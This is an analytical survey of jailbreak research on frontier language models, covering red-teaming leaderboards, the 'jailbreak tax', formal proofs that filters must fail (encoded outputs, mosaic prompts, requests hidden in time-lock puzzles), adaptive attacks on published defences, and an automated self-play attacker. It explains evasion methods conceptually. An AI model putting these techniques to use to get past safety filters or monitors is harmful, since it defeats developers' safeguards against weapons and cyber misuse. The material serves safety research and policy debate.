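Biology was the exception, as FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biological requests on any of the four models. Grok 4.3, the previous version of Grok, had ten among the expert-guided combinations. Grok 4.5 had none, though it was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3, or more so, to the other kinds of misuse.

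FAR.AI's finding of no universal biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 or Gemini is less reassuring than it looks, because its automatic grader may have missed some. In the validation sample, the grader missed a third of the real biological jailbreaks, a larger share than in any other category. If it missed the same share in the main test, a technique that worked on every biological request would score about 67%, below the 75% that FAR.AI requires of a universal jailbreak. Grading errors probably don't fully explain the result, since the misses may be concentrated among borderline answers and the same grader did identify ten universal biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3.

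### How GPT-5.6 Sol could pass one test and fail another

GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack in FAR.AI's test, but other testers had already jailbroken it. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a blog post by the security company Penligent, reports that, according to OpenAI's system card, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) also mentions a universal jailbreak that got Sol to help with cyberattacks. Adam Gleave is the chief executive of FAR.AI, and the same passage cites the leaderboard, so he evidently sees no conflict between the two findings.

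The tests differed in several ways. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, whereas expert red-teamers can see what fails and try something else. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's summary of a podcast interview, reports that Gleave described the leaderboard as deliberately not the hardest possible test.

The testers also gave Sol different tasks. FAR.AI sent it a question, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, and graded its reply. The institute's jailbreaks worked in long tasks where Sol used tools to look for software flaws and develop ways to exploit them. OpenAI considers jailbreaks that work in long tasks more serious. It argues that substantial help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, so an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for every turn will have to put in more and more effort and get worse results. An attacker with a universal jailbreak that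 works throughout the task doesn't need new ones.

Finally, the model's safeguards had changed between the tests. The institute attacked Sol before its launch, and OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the attacks the institute reported. FAR.AI tested the released model about a week later. Those jailbreaks may no longer have worked by then, although OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model.

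FAR.AI's minimum price of $14,200 for a jailbreak applies to someone who works through random combinations from its collection. An expert using another method might still find a jailbreak in a few hours. Even ten hours of work at $300 an hour would cost only $3,000. Failing FAR.AI's test is therefore strong evidence that a model's safeguards are weak, but passing it is much weaker evidence that they would stop a specialist.

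OpenAI had run its own automated searches for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip. Its measurements suggest that its protection was weaker for cyber requests than for biology. On a set of examples that OpenAI chose to be difficult, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biological cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases. The rates in ordinary use are probably different.

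### Gray Swan's results from late 2026

By the end of the year, the companies in FAR.AI's table had released newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has more recent figures. It estimates how likely a single jailbreak attempt is to get help with chemical or biological weapons. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, the estimate was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, from the same month, it was 5.7% and 6.2%.

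An occasional success is much less useful to an attacker than a universal jailbreak. At a success rate of 2.9% per attempt, someone who needs 100 answers would have to make about 3,400 attempts, and each failure would give the developer another chance to notice. With a universal jailbreak that works 75% of the time, they would need about 133. Attackers who adapt might succeed considerably more often than the average.

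Gray Swan also ran a public competition in November 2026, in which people attacked models without knowing which ones they were. Participants broke the hardest model to jailbreak, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, in 0.3% of attempts, and the easiest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, in 11.4%. Of the 4,508 participants, 1,179 broke a model at least once, and together they produced more than 157,000 breaks. Developers assessing their safeguards should probably worry more about this skilled minority than about the typical user.

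### A model with almost no resistance

Some models have much weaker safeguards than any in FAR.AI's leaderboard. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tried three jailbreaks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. With the jailbreaks, the attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every category.

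The three attacks took an attacker about 15, 45 and 150 minutes. The quickest was also the most successful, working 100% of the time. Somebody had already posted it on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked on the new one without changes. The model would have scored perfectly on a test that used only direct requests.

Struppek and colleagues attacked the model through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have added classifiers or blocked a jailbreak that was already public. The attack therefore didn't depend on the model's open weights. Open weights make a difference later, because DeepSeek can't fix the copies that other people have downloaded.

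### Whether a jailbroken model is also a weaker one

Earlier researchers found that jailbreaking a model made it worse at its work, a loss they called the "jailbreak tax". If the loss were large, a developer could argue that even a successful attacker would get only poor help.

Zhu and colleagues measured how much jailbreaks reduce the performance of five Claude models. They asked the models harmless questions about biology and other sciences, with and without each of their 28 jailbreaks. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, since a determined attacker would do the same. The least capable model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, and the most capable, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, lost 7.7%. A weaker model often can't make sense of an elaborate jailbreak and never gets to the question, while a stronger one can understand the jailbreak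 and still answer the question.

With jailbreaks applied, Opus 4.6 still scored higher on average than the older Sonnet 4.5 without them on all five sets of questions. On GPQA, the scores were 87.3% and 74.2%. Someone who jailbreaks a new model therefore gets most of its improvement over the old one. If a company releases a more capable model with equally strong safeguards, a successful jailbreak becomes more useful to an attacker.

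The averages also include many clumsy jailbreaks. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which was the best at getting past Anthropic's classifiers, reduced Opus 4.6's scores by only about 2%, so an attacker using it would lose almost none of the model's capability.

The loss was larger when the task required more reasoning. Across all models, it averaged 21.8% on GPQA and 12.0% on a set of biology questions that depended mostly on recall. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues also had a version of Opus 4.6 carry out longer biology tasks with tools. Nine jailbreaks reduced its scores by an average of 40%, with individual losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%.

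A developer shouldn't rely on that 40%, because the researchers had adapted jailbreaks designed for single questions. Someone who designed one for long tasks would probably lose less of the model's ability. That seems to have happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, since the jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute found appeared, according to Penligent, to leave its performance on public tests of offensive cyber skills intact. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding when Struppek and colleagues jailbroke it.

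The main study has weaknesses. It covers only one company's models, it assumes that harmless questions are a fair substitute for harmful ones, and most of its jailbreaks don't defeat current classifiers. But its authors advise against counting on a jailbreak tax in a safety case, even though their employer would benefit from a large one.

### What investment explains and what nobody has measured

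The UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI both attribute the large differences between developers mainly to how much work each has put into safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* notes that the two companies whose models held up, Anthropic and OpenAI, had each spent at least a year improving layered defences. Anthropic introduced these for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI for ChatGPT Agent that July. Grok's safeguards improved only in biology, which also looks like the result of targeted work.

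Davies's comparison of five hours for biology with ten minutes for other harms is probably the best evidence for this explanation. Both figures come from the same model, so a difference in general intelligence can't explain the gap. The UK AI Security Institute points out that misuse is also easier to block when similar requests have few legitimate uses, so investment may not explain the whole gap. None of these tests recorded how much the developers had spent, so we can't use them to estimate how much protection another million dollars would buy.

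If investment is the main cause, the weaker developers could improve a lot without a scientific breakthrough. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack for which defences already exist. Copying those defences might turn a ten-minute jailbreak into one that takes seven hours. There is much less evidence that more of the same work would eventually stop every attacker, and Davies thinks the field is "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries.

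The tests also don't measure harm. FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. The UK AI Security Institute warns that its results on biological requests do not show whether a novice could use the information. A jailbreak that succeeds in these tests may therefore help a real attacker a lot or very little.

Prices and success rates leave out some of the attacker's time and expenses. FAR.AI's formula includes the fees for using a model, but not the attacker's labour or the accounts a developer might close. A $58 jailbreak could cost much more if the developer closes accounts quickly.

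The most useful missing measurement is how many hours the same experts, free to adapt their attacks, would need to find a universal jailbreak for each leading model. The UK AI Security Institute measures such hours but often doesn't name the models. FAR.AI names the models but uses fixed attacks, and Gray Swan's competition lets people adapt but reports how often single attempts succeed. A regulator that wanted to set a release threshold in hours of expert effort would first have to arrange that comparison.

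## Whether jailbreaks can be solved at all

Red-teaming can't show that a model has no jailbreaks, but a mathematical proof might show whether a model without jailbreaks is possible. Since 2023, several research groups have published proofs that particular safeguards must sometimes fail. Each proof makes assumptions about the model, the filter or the attacker, so its importance for release decisions depends on how well those assumptions fit real systems.

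### Prompts that bring out a suppressed behaviour

Safety training makes harmful behaviour rare. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that rarity is not enough. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

P is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text, and P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities under its bad and good parts. α is the weight of the bad part before any prompt, and safety training makes it very small.

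A prompt changes these weights. If its sentences are much more typical of the bad part than of the good part, the model's continuation shifts towards the bad part, much as a few lines of a contract lead a model to continue in legal language. The theorem assumes that the bad part behaves badly whatever the prompt. It also assumes that the two parts never become too similar: each further sentence from the bad part must, on average, favour that part by a factor of at least e^β. Under these assumptions, there is a prompt of

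(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences that makes the model behave almost as badly as its bad part does. The small number ε is the remaining gap, on a scale of behaviour from −1 to +1.

Suppose α is one in a billion and β is 10, both within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. Each sentence then multiplies the odds in favour of the bad part by about 22,000. After two sentences the odds are about one to two, and after three they are more than 10,000 to one. If better training made the behaviour a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need less than one extra sentence. Other common precautions also only lengthen the prompt the attacker needs. A fixed safety instruction at the start of every conversation adds an amount roughly proportional to the instruction's length, and picking the best of n answers adds ln(n)/β sentences.

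Wolf and colleagues tried this on a safety-trained Llama 2 model. They couldn't extract its bad part, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used the copy's text as prompts. The original model took on the bad behaviour after roughly three sentences, close to the theory's estimate. They estimated that β was about five times as high in the safety-trained model as in one without such training. They conjecture from this that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

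The paper's abstract applies the result to any behaviour with a "finite probability", but the theorem also requires the behaviour to belong to a distinct part of the model that stays distinct as the prompt grows. The experiments covered traits such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, and it is less clear that knowledge of weapons forms such a part. The theorem also concerns only the next sentence, so it doesn't guarantee the long, accurate answers that a universal jailbreak has to produce. If a developer relies on training alone, the theorem is a serious obstacle to meeting the standard that no jailbreak exists, but it doesn't cover a separate classifier that checks what the model writes.

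### Outputs that a filter cannot interpret

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines such filters, particularly those that judge a text by its meaning. It starts from Rice's theorem (1953). According to the theorem, if some computer programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that behaviour.

Chatbots read and write programs, and no filter can perfectly judge all their conversations by what those programs would do. If a perfect detector of harmful programs existed, we could use it to find out whether any given program X ever finishes. We would write a new program that runs X in isolation and then does something harmful if X finishes. The detector would flag the new program if and only if X finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for all programs, so a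 perfect detector can't exist.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but they cite virus detection as evidence that the difficulty is real anyway. The theorem rules out a filter that blocks every harmful program and no harmless ones. A filter could still block every harmful program by also blocking any program it couldn't verify as harmless. A developer may accept many wrongly blocked programs in order to miss very few harmful ones.

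Their other proof does apply to texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible encoding to its answer when a user asks, and that the filter sees only the encoded answer and has no information about which encodings the user can reverse. If the filter forbids even one text, some encoding turns that text into any given allowed text. A user who can reverse the encoding gets the forbidden content, so the filter has to block the allowed text too. The filter therefore has to block everything or allow everything.

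Glukhov and colleagues prove that output filters can't provide perfect safety on their own, but they say that their strict result doesn't cover filters that see both the request and the answer, as developers' classifiers usually do. A simple cipher also turns an answer into obvious gibberish, which a filter can block, although this would block some honest uses of encoded text too. The proof includes no estimate of how often a filter that reads the whole conversation would fail.

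### Harmful tasks made of harmless parts

An attacker may be able to carry out a harmful task using only harmless answers. Glukhov and colleagues describe "mosaic prompts", in which someone divides the task into harmless pieces, asks for each in a separate conversation and combines the answers. Ransomware, for example, consists of functions that each have ordinary uses, so there are no grounds for blocking a request for any one of them if a filter sees only one conversation at a time.

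If a model is allowed to give only two different answers, an attacker could in theory let one stand for 0 and the other for 1, and extract a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a text of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 conversations, giving a developer that monitors accounts many chances to notice. Extracting the text in larger pieces is more practical, but the attacker has to know which pieces to request and how they fit together.

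The need to divide the work into separate requests protects against novices more than experts. Someone who already understands a weapon or a piece of malware can do this sensibly, while a novice may not know what to ask for or when an answer is wrong. Glukhov and colleagues warn that users may sometimes learn the overall structure of the task from the model, so the protection is incomplete.

Users can get help with a harmful task without a jailbreak by splitting it into harmless questions that the developer permits the model to answer. A model could therefore meet a no-jailbreak standard and still help with an attack. A residual-risk standard can account for this if the developer counts help from permitted answers as well as from jailbreaks. The same help may count for little under a marginal-risk standard, because people can often get those answers from other models or a search engine.

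### Prompts that a faster filter cannot recognise

Developers usually want a filter that uses less computing power than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference can let an attacker hide a request from the filter.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that one person can make quickly but nobody else can solve quickly, even with many computers working in parallel. The puzzle in the proof starts with a number and squares it repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret prime numbers. For example, if n is 77 and the starting number is 2, ten squarings give 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can work out that two squarings give the same result. With a far larger n and a huge number of squarings, the person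 who chose the primes still has a shortcut, but everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

The theorem starts from any source of sufficiently varied innocent prompts. It states that there exist an attacker and a model such that the attacker's prompts draw harmful answers from the model, yet no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell those prompts from innocent ones. The construction has four steps:

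1. The attacker makes a puzzle and uses its solution as the key to encrypt a harmful request.
2. A program that writes innocent prompts makes random choices as it goes. The attacker replaces those choices with the puzzle and the encrypted request, which look equally random, so the result reads like an ordinary prompt.
3. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle and sees nothing unusual.
4. The model works out the choices from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

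The proof extends to filters with far more computing time if the attacker and the model share a secret key, or if the attacker can use a public key that belongs to the model. Ball and colleagues also prove a version for outputs, in which even a filter with more computing power than the model cannot tell the model's harmful answers from harmless ones. That version is less relevant to jailbreaks because it fits answers with harmful consequences nobody can foresee, such as a business plan with a hidden flaw, whereas a jailbreaker has to be able to read and use the answer.

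These theorems all establish that *some* model defeats the filter. The model in the fourth step does so because its designers built it to look for hidden puzzles. An ordinary model isn't built to do that, and an attacker who told it to would first have to get the instruction past the filter. Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. Their example is a 2016 theft of over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain, which used a flaw people had considered theoretical. That is a good reason not to trust a fast filter completely, but it isn't evidence that any commercial model has this weakness. For existing systems, then, the theorem bears on whether a developer could *prove* that no jailbreak exists.

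### A decade of broken defences

Practical experience is a better reason for pessimism than these proofs. Researchers have known since about 2013 that changes a person would barely notice can make an AI classifier mislabel an image. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that an attacker can often reduce a classifier's accuracy from superhuman to the level of random guessing.

*The Attacker Moves Second* recounts how many researchers proposed defences and others regularly broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated images. Some defences have lasted. Training a classifier against the worst changes that an algorithm can find at each step gives meaningful protection against changes of that kind, and "certified" defences come with a mathematical guarantee. But both rely on a limit to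 what the attacker may do, such as changing each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that the problem remains largely unsolved even within such limits.

Some researchers argue that language models are harder to defend than image models, for several reasons. A jailbreaker can type anything, so there is no natural limit on attacks that a guarantee of safety could be based on. "Harmful" also has no formal definition, so researchers often ask another language model to judge the answers, and that judge makes mistakes and may itself be open to attack. Defenders also can't easily find their own worst weaknesses. An algorithm can adjust an image's pixels gradually and measure whether each change makes the attack more effective, but words don't change gradually. When these researchers were writing, human experts still found better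 attacks than automated methods did.

Rando and colleagues also consider reasons for optimism. One is that stopping jailbreaks might be easier than protecting image classifiers, because a classifier has to label every picture correctly while a chatbot only has to avoid certain answers. They reply that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, including a series of harmless answers. Another is that newer models are harder to attack. They respond that protection against typical attacks may have improved, but protection against the worst ones has barely changed. The UK AI Security Institute's results are more encouraging. Its experts broke both of the models it compared, which supports Rando and colleagues, but they needed hours instead of minutes for the newer one. How much progress this represents depends on whether the goal is to rule out attacks entirely or to make them take more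 effort.

*The Attacker Moves Second* tested whether defences for language models were repeating the history of image classifiers. Its researchers, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. The defences failed whatever their design:

- One set of defences adds protective instructions to the prompt. For two of these, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to over 95% with adaptive ones.
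- Other defences train the model on examples of attacks. One of them, Circuit Breakers, failed against every jailbreak in the test.
- Of four separate filters, three let through more than 90% of attacks and the fourth let through 71%.

The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. Collectively, the participants succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

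Only two of the 12 defences were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, and the other ten dealt with prompt injection. The attackers also had ample computing power and, against the filters, could see a score for how suspicious each attempt looked, which a real chatbot user would rarely see. The study tested whether the defences could fail, not how much it would cost to break them, so its results help little in setting a price standard. They matter more for a gate that a model passes only if red-teamers find no universal jailbreak, because those testers must be free to adapt.

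### What is possible without perfection

None of the proofs shows that jailbreaks must be easy to find in a real system with several layers of safeguards. Encryption is useful even though anyone could in principle break a typical cipher by trying every key, because that would take far too long. *The Attacker Moves Second* accepts that a defence can be secure in this sense, but says that one is nowhere near that secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it within 24 hours.

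The theorem of Wolf and colleagues implies that a prompt of only a few sentences can jailbreak a model, which is compatible with this reply because a short prompt can still be hard to find. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^240 possible sequences of 60 words. Attackers don't search at random, so this number is a poor measure of the actual difficulty, but so is the length of the prompt. The proof constructs its prompt by drawing text from the model's bad part, which someone typing into a closed model can't reach directly. Attackers could instead train a badly behaved copy, as the researchers did, but only if they have a similar enough model to train.

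A more serious difficulty is proving that a model is hard to jailbreak. Cryptographers can often link the effort needed to break a cipher to a mathematical problem that many people have tried and failed to solve efficiently. AI developers have no such problem to rely on. According to Rando and colleagues, none of the existing types of defence for language models allows a formal analysis of its security. Any estimate of the effort a jailbreak requires therefore depends on the attacks that testers have tried. A developer that wants to deter novices needs much less security than a cipher provides, so it may well be able to make jailbreaks hard enough, but the evidence that it has done so will always be provisional.

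Another reply is that the main theorem of Ball and colleagues applies only if the filter is much faster than the model, and a developer could use a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues respond that the developer would then have to make the filter trustworthy, and a developer who knew how to do that could use the trustworthy system in place of the original model.

This response is persuasive when nobody trusts the model itself, but less so for jailbreaks, where the main adversary is the user. A filter only has to allow or block, so a developer can make it far more cautious than a useful assistant could be. An attacker also has to fool both the filter and the model with the same conversation. The main drawback is cost, since a filter as large as the model could roughly double the computing needed for each conversation. A developer could save money by sending only suspicious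 conversations to the large filter, but a cheaper filter would then have to pick those out, and an attacker could concentrate on fooling that one.

The experiments don't show how well strong filters would work. At least three of the four filters in *The Attacker Moves Second* were small classifiers based on BERT, a language model from 2018, so their failure is weak evidence about filters the size of a leading chatbot. The proofs also don't cover filters that examine a model's internal calculations, which developers can access in their own models. Strong filters of either kind could still make mistakes, but we can't infer from the proofs how many.

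### Whether attackers or defenders gain more from computing power

If safeguards can't be made perfect, it matters whether they get harder or easier to break as attackers and defenders both use more resources. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), a study led by FAR.AI, measured this on openly available models, the largest more than a thousand times the size of the smallest. Most were classifiers for simple tasks, such as detecting spam or judging whether a film review was positive. The attacks added short strings of text that made the models give wrong answers.

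Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with about 124 million. By contrast, attackers' success rate rose smoothly as they used more computing power.

Howe and colleagues then trained models on successful attacks and compared the two sides' spending. Extra training did make attacks more expensive, but less than proportionally. If D is the computing power spent on defence and A is the amount an attacker needs for a given success rate, the relationship is roughly

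A ∝ D^s, with s below 1.

If s were 0.5, a defender that spent 100 times as much would make the attack only ten times as expensive. When both sides doubled their spending, the attacker did better. But the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and the researchers think that if the trend continues, large enough models might cost more to attack than to defend.

Even if the cost of an attack rises more slowly than spending on defense (an exponent below 1), the defense can be good enough for a developer, at least until someone publishes a universal jailbreak. A large company can spend millions of dollars on training and spread that spending across all its users. A novice may have only a few thousand dollars to spend on an attack, and could be unable to afford one that costs ten times as much.

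The study is a weak basis for forecasts about leading chatbots. One of its main attacks needs access to the model's parameters, which users of a closed model don't have, and misclassifying an email is a much simpler failure than giving usable help with a weapon. It still suggests that a developer shouldn't expect a larger model to meet a standard based on the price of a jailbreak without further safety training, or that price to rise as fast as its own spending.

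### Training against an automated attacker

OpenAI applied this kind of training on a much larger scale in *GPT-Red* (July 2026). It used self-play to train an AI model, also called GPT-Red, solely to attack other models. GPT-Red got a reward when it made a defending model fail, and the defenders got one when they resisted the attack and still completed their task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this as for some of its largest training runs after pretraining.

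By the end, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. In a test against the older GPT-5.1, it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. This weakens one of Rando and colleagues' reasons for pessimism, that automated attacks lag behind human ones. In another test, GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then got the real one to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

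OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of this kind, it failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI reports no loss of general ability and no increase in needless refusals, so the model doesn't seem to have become safer simply by doing less.

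The 0.05% figure measures resistance to the attacker that helped to train the model, and a different attacker might do better. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. Against Sol, its success rate is still somewhere below 10%. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on the system, lists Milad Nasr and Kai Xiao among its researchers. Both also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*, so the project included people who knew how easily a defence can look strong against familiar attacks. OpenAI says it will keep using human and outside red-teamers.

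These results all concern prompt injection, so they don't show that Sol resists jailbreaks equally well, and the UK AI Security Institute's pre-launch attacks suggest that it didn't. Self-play may also be harder to apply to jailbreaks. Many prompt injections are easy to check automatically, for example by looking at whether the model sent a file. To reward an attacker for a successful jailbreak, a developer needs an automatic judge that can tell, for example, whether an answer about virology would really help someone make a weapon. If the judge is often wrong, the attacker can learn to elicit answers that only look dangerous, and the defender will train against the wrong attacks.

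## The case for a gate

The fact that no developer can rule out jailbreaks doesn't by itself show that developers should hold models back. The case for a deployment gate also depends on what a jailbroken model would let people do. It has five premises:

1. Past some level of capability, a model gives many people the means to cause mass harm.
2. From then on, safeguards hold the harm back, and the model's inability no longer does.
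3. The attackers who matter can afford to break the safeguards.
4. Nobody can undo some of the harm once the model has given its help.
5. Holding the model back prevents more harm than it causes.

If all five premises are true, a developer should keep the model from the public until its safeguards are good enough. People can accept several of them without accepting the conclusion. Anthropic, for example, supplies much of the evidence below and still sells access to its models.

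### Whether models help novices make biological weapons

The argument needs a threshold, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes one. A model crosses it if it materially helps someone with minimal scientific training towards an attack with at least 100 casualties, beyond what search engines, published papers and other public tools offer. Some security officials think AI could have effects on this scale. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic intelligence agency, warned in October 2026 that AI could change the threat from biological weapons, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

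The best evidence against the premise is a trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading AI models. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. This was surprising because, according to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virologists on a test of troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

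Those percentages represent about four people versus five, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a positive trend, with the AI group ahead on 16 of 17 finer measures of progress.

The models may also have failed for a reason that no longer applies. In one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA and a method for joining them before starting lab work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 succeeded, which suggested that the others lacked practical skill. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans checked the participants' notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026) and found that only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so 41% of those who could have succeeded did. The models had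 often given wrong advice, including mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

The 41% may overstate how often novices would succeed with a better model, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Seventeen of the 29 still failed. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that people can learn basic techniques within weeks and that the simplest routes to misuse need only foundational skills, but they accept that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years to learn. The protection from inexperience therefore depends on how often a novice would meet a problem that neither the instructions nor the model could solve.

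Models help novices much more with work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks as those with only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, also cites evidence that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. But a novice may not be able to follow accurate guidance, or even ask for it properly. In a trial for *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection asked 20 people to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with help from either its own model, Beam, or the Chinese model Kimi K3. Seventeen scored zero. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices, though it tested only one pathogen.

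The premise is plausible but unproven for complete novices. The trials provide less evidence about the many people who already have laboratory training. Jia and colleagues cite an estimate that US institutions awarded 131,500 biology degrees in 2022 alone. If models can supply the expert judgement that most of these graduates lack, "many people" may be true even if novices keep failing.

### Whether models help people carry out cyberattacks

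*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) also found little benefit for cyberattackers in a trial with 2025 models. The 157 participants tried to complete three simulated attacks from beginning to end. AI access made no statistically significant difference to most completion rates, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks. On the easiest one, AI raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for participants with technical backgrounds. Refusals may have lowered these figures, since half of the participants with AI access had at least one request refused.

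That trial measured how well a person attacks with a model's help. By the end of 2026, some models could carry out an entire attack themselves. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every time it tried to break in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

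The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real company might well have detected the attack. Still, a novice who can hand the entire attack to a model no longer has to learn much, so the modest results of the 2025 trial are a poor guide to how much these models would help novices.

Criminals and spies have already used weaker models in this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacktivist, several profit-seeking criminals and a state spy who each kept up campaigns against multiple victims. A year earlier, such campaigns would have required many skilled operators. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic found that the way attackers orchestrate AI now distinguishes the high-risk ones, as technical skill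 once did. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, though the NCSC added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses.

These cases involve theft, extortion and espionage, which are serious but fall short of mass harm. This complicates the premise, because the evidence that AI makes attackers more capable is much better for cyberattacks than for biology, where the fear of mass casualties is easier to justify.

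### When safeguards take over from inability

Anthropic says tests clearly showed that two of its 2025 models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It says it "cannot make that same assurance" about today's models. The change is even clearer in cybersecurity, where Anthropic says only safeguards keep Fable 5 from giving its users the unique offensive abilities of its twin, Mythos 5.

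The premise requires safeguards to be what prevents an attacker from getting the model's help, and a developer that can no longer show its model to be harmless has no other way to prevent this. One could object that being unable to rule out a danger is different from having found one, and that an attacker would also need materials, a place to work and the ability to avoid the police. This is a good reason to doubt that a jailbreak would lead straight to a catastrophe, but the premise doesn't require safeguards to be the only barrier to one.

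In one of Anthropic's cases, safeguards limited the help a researcher got from Claude. The researcher, who was in a region where Anthropic doesn't offer its services, spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked such work on the stronger models, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic thinks provided mostly clerical help.

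Other cases offer less support for a gate, because one that tested only for jailbreaks would not have prevented them. A customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, an entire grant application for research on how poxviruses evade the immune system. Two other researchers worked on toxins largely without interruption. None of them needed a jailbreak, because Anthropic had designed its classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, and this was research with legitimate uses.

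The danger these projects posed is also in dispute. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read the report before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic says it is not claiming that the scientists intended harm, and its evidence supports this more cautious description.

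### Whether the attackers who matter can break the safeguards

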